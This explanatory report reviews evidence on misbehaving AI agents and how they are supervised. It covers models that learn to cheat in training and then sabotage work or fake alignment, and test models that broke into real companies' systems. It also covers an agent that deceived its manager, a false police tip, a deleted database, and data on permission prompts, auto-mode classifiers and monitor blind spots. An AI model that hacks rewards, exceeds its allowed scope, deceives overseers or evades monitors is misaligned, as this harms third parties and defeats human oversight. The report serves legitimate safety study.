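Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though most sometimes blocked or altered the work openly. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 12 of its runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. The case is also an imperfect fit for Anwar et al.'s argument, because the agent deceived its manager but acted against its assigned task. In another scenario, the harmful goal was the user's, and GPT-5.5 helped him, a company founder, hide from investors a payment to himself.

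### From cheating in training to wider misbehaviour

Changing a model's training gives better evidence about causes, since researchers can compare the model before and after. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to be aligned. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

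Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment, in which the company trained a more recent model on 80 flawed training environments found in its own collection. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies and tampered with its own reward. In one simulation, which imitated a security incident that OpenAI had disclosed that summer, the model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

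Anthropic chose only flawed environments for this training, so the experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to but doesn't measure how much it contributes to the behaviour of released models. Flawed environments are still common enough to matter. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks.

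### Four incidents during security tests

Some of these behaviours have also appeared outside simulations. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In four incidents in 2026, models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, although the models were told in every prompt that they had no internet access. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the organisations had not noticed anything.

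| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped |
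| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's system after making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it published a fuller assessment and withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a narrow task.

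The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. When researchers replayed key moments with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 wrote more often that they might be, but it carried on about as often as before. These tests are much more rigorous than an anecdote, and they include the kind of comparison the critics had found missing.

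Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so the incidents support only a modest version of the claim about goal-directedness. Mythos 5 did seek resources in pursuit of a goal, since its plan required money, accounts and access, but nothing suggests that it sought them for any other purpose. The early Opus 4.6 is almost a counterexample to the claim about self-preservation. It tried to abandon the exercise, and when the command for doing so didn't work, it tried seven more times.

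### How much was underspecification?

None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, which explains a good part of what happened. In replays, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system 69% of the time. When the researchers added a notice on that system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was just reading. An explicit note from the operator stopped the interaction completely. The internal research model gave up the task every time if its instructions allowed it to and the replay began soon after its target had shut down. Like many of the agents in UnderSpecBench, Opus 4.7 had settled on a plausible target without checking.

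Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse because it stated the relevant rule and then argued its way out of applying it. At one point it wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and not okay, but in the same piece of reasoning it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Complete instructions would also have had a limited effect. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time after the model had taken three more turns.

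The statement about internet access was also false, which is worse than an omission because it gave the models a reason to think that whatever they reached must be simulated. Anthropic accepts that the set-up contributed, and now asks its testing partners to tell models not to access the internet instead of telling them they have no access.

To see whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside company's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger, because another AI steered each test towards misbehaviour. The two newer models also took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated,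 which this time was true.

All of this comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR has since published two assessments of the company that are separate from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a company report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up research.

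### Training agents to behave better

Question 50 asks where such behaviour comes from and how training could reduce it. Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or program was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, the incidents resemble CoinRun, since an assumption that held throughout training failed outside it.

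One remedy is to train models on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and to reward them only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and one without. Its staff found the version without them more usable, and the company released that one, which it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a wider range of these environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

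*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of teaching good behaviour to older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score too, but did not improve results on separate audits. The kind of benchmark that question 50 calls for could therefore mislead developers who also train on similar cases.

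## Why agents are hard to supervise

Training does not yet prevent bad behaviour reliably, so people also need ways to detect and stop it. Anwar and colleagues expect agents to work in many different settings with little supervision, which makes automated monitoring necessary. They give three reasons why overseeing an agent is hard. First, people are biased and can judge only tasks they could do themselves. Second, a misaligned agent may try to evade its monitor to avoid a penalty for misbehaving. Third, an agent that keeps learning may adapt to its monitor if it has information about how the monitor works, and so pass the monitor's checks without behaving well.

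### What people are able to check

Anwar et al. mention one bias, sycophancy, which is the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. If an agent reports success confidently and agreeably, its user may accept work that an impartial judge would reject.

Anwar et al.'s claim about ability is a little too strong, because checking is often easier than doing. A user who couldn't write a program to sort invoices can still see whether the invoices are in order. But some mistakes don't show in the result. Few people who approve a change to a routing rule know every service that depends on it. Anwar et al. see a similar limit for automated monitors, since a less capable model may be unable to judge the work of a more capable one.

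Agents also produce far more records than people can read. To look for more incidents like the four break-ins during its security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. A first automated pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person reading one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million.

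### How people supervise coding agents

Some of the best evidence on supervision in practice comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could also let it approve actions automatically, interrupting it if something looked wrong.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that agents' longest stretches of unattended work had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These were extreme cases, about one in a thousand. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

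Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in only when they need to. The press report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, describes the pattern less favourably, saying that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often as new users but still didn't interrupt about 91% of turns.

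Interrupting also works only if the user is quick enough. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds.

### An experiment with permission prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

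Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. How often people refuse dangerous commands is a more useful measure, and Anthropic tested this in an experiment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a classifier that reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

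The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. But fatigue can't fully explain why testers let dangerous commands through, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

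The testers probably weren't reading closely, which is a different weakness from the ones Anwar and colleagues describe. The commands were clearly dangerous, so most professional testers could presumably have recognised them, and the agents weren't flattering anyone.

People seem to review bigger decisions more carefully. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single permission prompts. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because users may reject a plan simply because they want something different, without seeing any danger in it. But the difference is a reason to ask people a few important questions instead of hundreds of trivial ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

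The experiment has some limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, though knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. And the experiment counted only missed dangers, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's article doesn't include a false alarm rate to compare with the 89%.

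Records of real use also suggest this. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

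### The remaining 11%

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees in a blog post with the same title that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

That adds up quickly. Suppose that an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and that the check has an independent 89% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

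1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69

or about 69%. The real figure could be lower, because the check's mistakes may not be independent. If all ten actions were nearly identical, auto mode might block either all of them or none, and the chance would be closer to 11%.

How much this matters depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. In the earlier example, a 1,000-step run had a 63% chance of at least one serious error. A reviewer who stopped 13.6% of errors would lower that chance only to about 58%, while a check that stopped 89% would lower it to about 10%.

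Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page it reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test such attacks, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The result is weak evidence that auto mode helps, though, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would also like to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that the monitor's mistakes would matter less.

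On this evidence, asking people to approve every step is a weak safeguard, and an automated check can do considerably better. But the experimenters planted the dangerous commands, and no agent was trying to get them past the check, so the result doesn't resolve Anwar and colleagues' concern about agents that evade their monitors or learn to satisfy them.

### Agents that work against their monitors

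As evidence of evasion, Anwar et al. (2024) cited the GPT-4 trading agent that hid its illegal trade from its manager. More recently, Anthropic found that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious of its four test incidents, the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic found no attempt by the model to evade oversight. A monitor can evidently fail even when the agent isn't trying to defeat it, so the problem is somewhat broader than Anwar et al. suggest.

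An agent has to know something about a monitor to adapt to it. Anwar et al. cite an early experiment in which a model, told that another model was scoring it, tried to manipulate the scorer instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra can recognise when it is in a test. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but a good result is less reassuring if the model may have known that someone was watching.

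Clearer evidence comes from training, where models adapt to whatever judges them. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic also tries not to train on models' written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide it, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. When it later added a monitor to its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

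These precautions and failures occurred during training, but Anwar and colleagues were mainly concerned with agents that keep learning while in use. An agent that keeps notes on which actions its monitor blocked would be a closer example of what they had in mind.

### A false murder tip

Sometimes an agent's mistake goes unnoticed because nobody is watching. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form.

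Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions to the model and the tip it sent. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the website contained no description of the killer.

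The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server or worked around restrictions on data and tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins.

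None of Anwar and colleagues' three reasons explains the delay very well. Anyone who compared the tip with the web page could have seen that the tip was false, and the record was in Anthropic's own logs. A more likely cause is that Anthropic reviewed too few of those logs promptly. In August, Anthropic wrote that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It didn't find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until that month, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

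Reviewing every action in real time might not have been enough either. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so a monitor would have had to work out that a false murder tip counts as destructive. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Combining monitors and testing them

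Anwar and colleagues suspect that no single monitor will catch everything, because a monitor can fail in so many ways. For question 51, on building more robust monitors, they propose learning the strengths and weaknesses of different kinds of monitor and combining them.

Anthropic's tests on the first three break-ins support this. Auto mode would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions. The monitor that reads reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack but flagged the other two. Together they would have caught all three, although the second monitor works after the fact, so it could only have reported the research model's attack, not stopped it. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably catch all of these behaviours, but this is less impressive because the company built them after the incidents.

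Combining safeguards helps less if they miss the same things. In the experiment with permission prompts, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused 13.6% of those, or about 16, but they refused six. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

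Anthropic has added several safeguards since the break-ins. In its high-risk evaluations, a classifier now blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated systems also review most other internal use of its frontier agents after the fact. But alerts only help if people take them seriously, and Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

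Anwar and colleagues recommend evaluating monitors by treating the monitored agent as an adversary (question 52). Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did something close to this in a two-week trial of auto mode. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

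Apollo tested the new version of auto mode on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. According to Anthropic, Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of how much auto mode misses in everyday use. The attacks also came from a fixed collection. An agent that changed its approach after each blocked attempt would be a harder test, and one more relevant to Anwar et al.'s concern about agents that learn.
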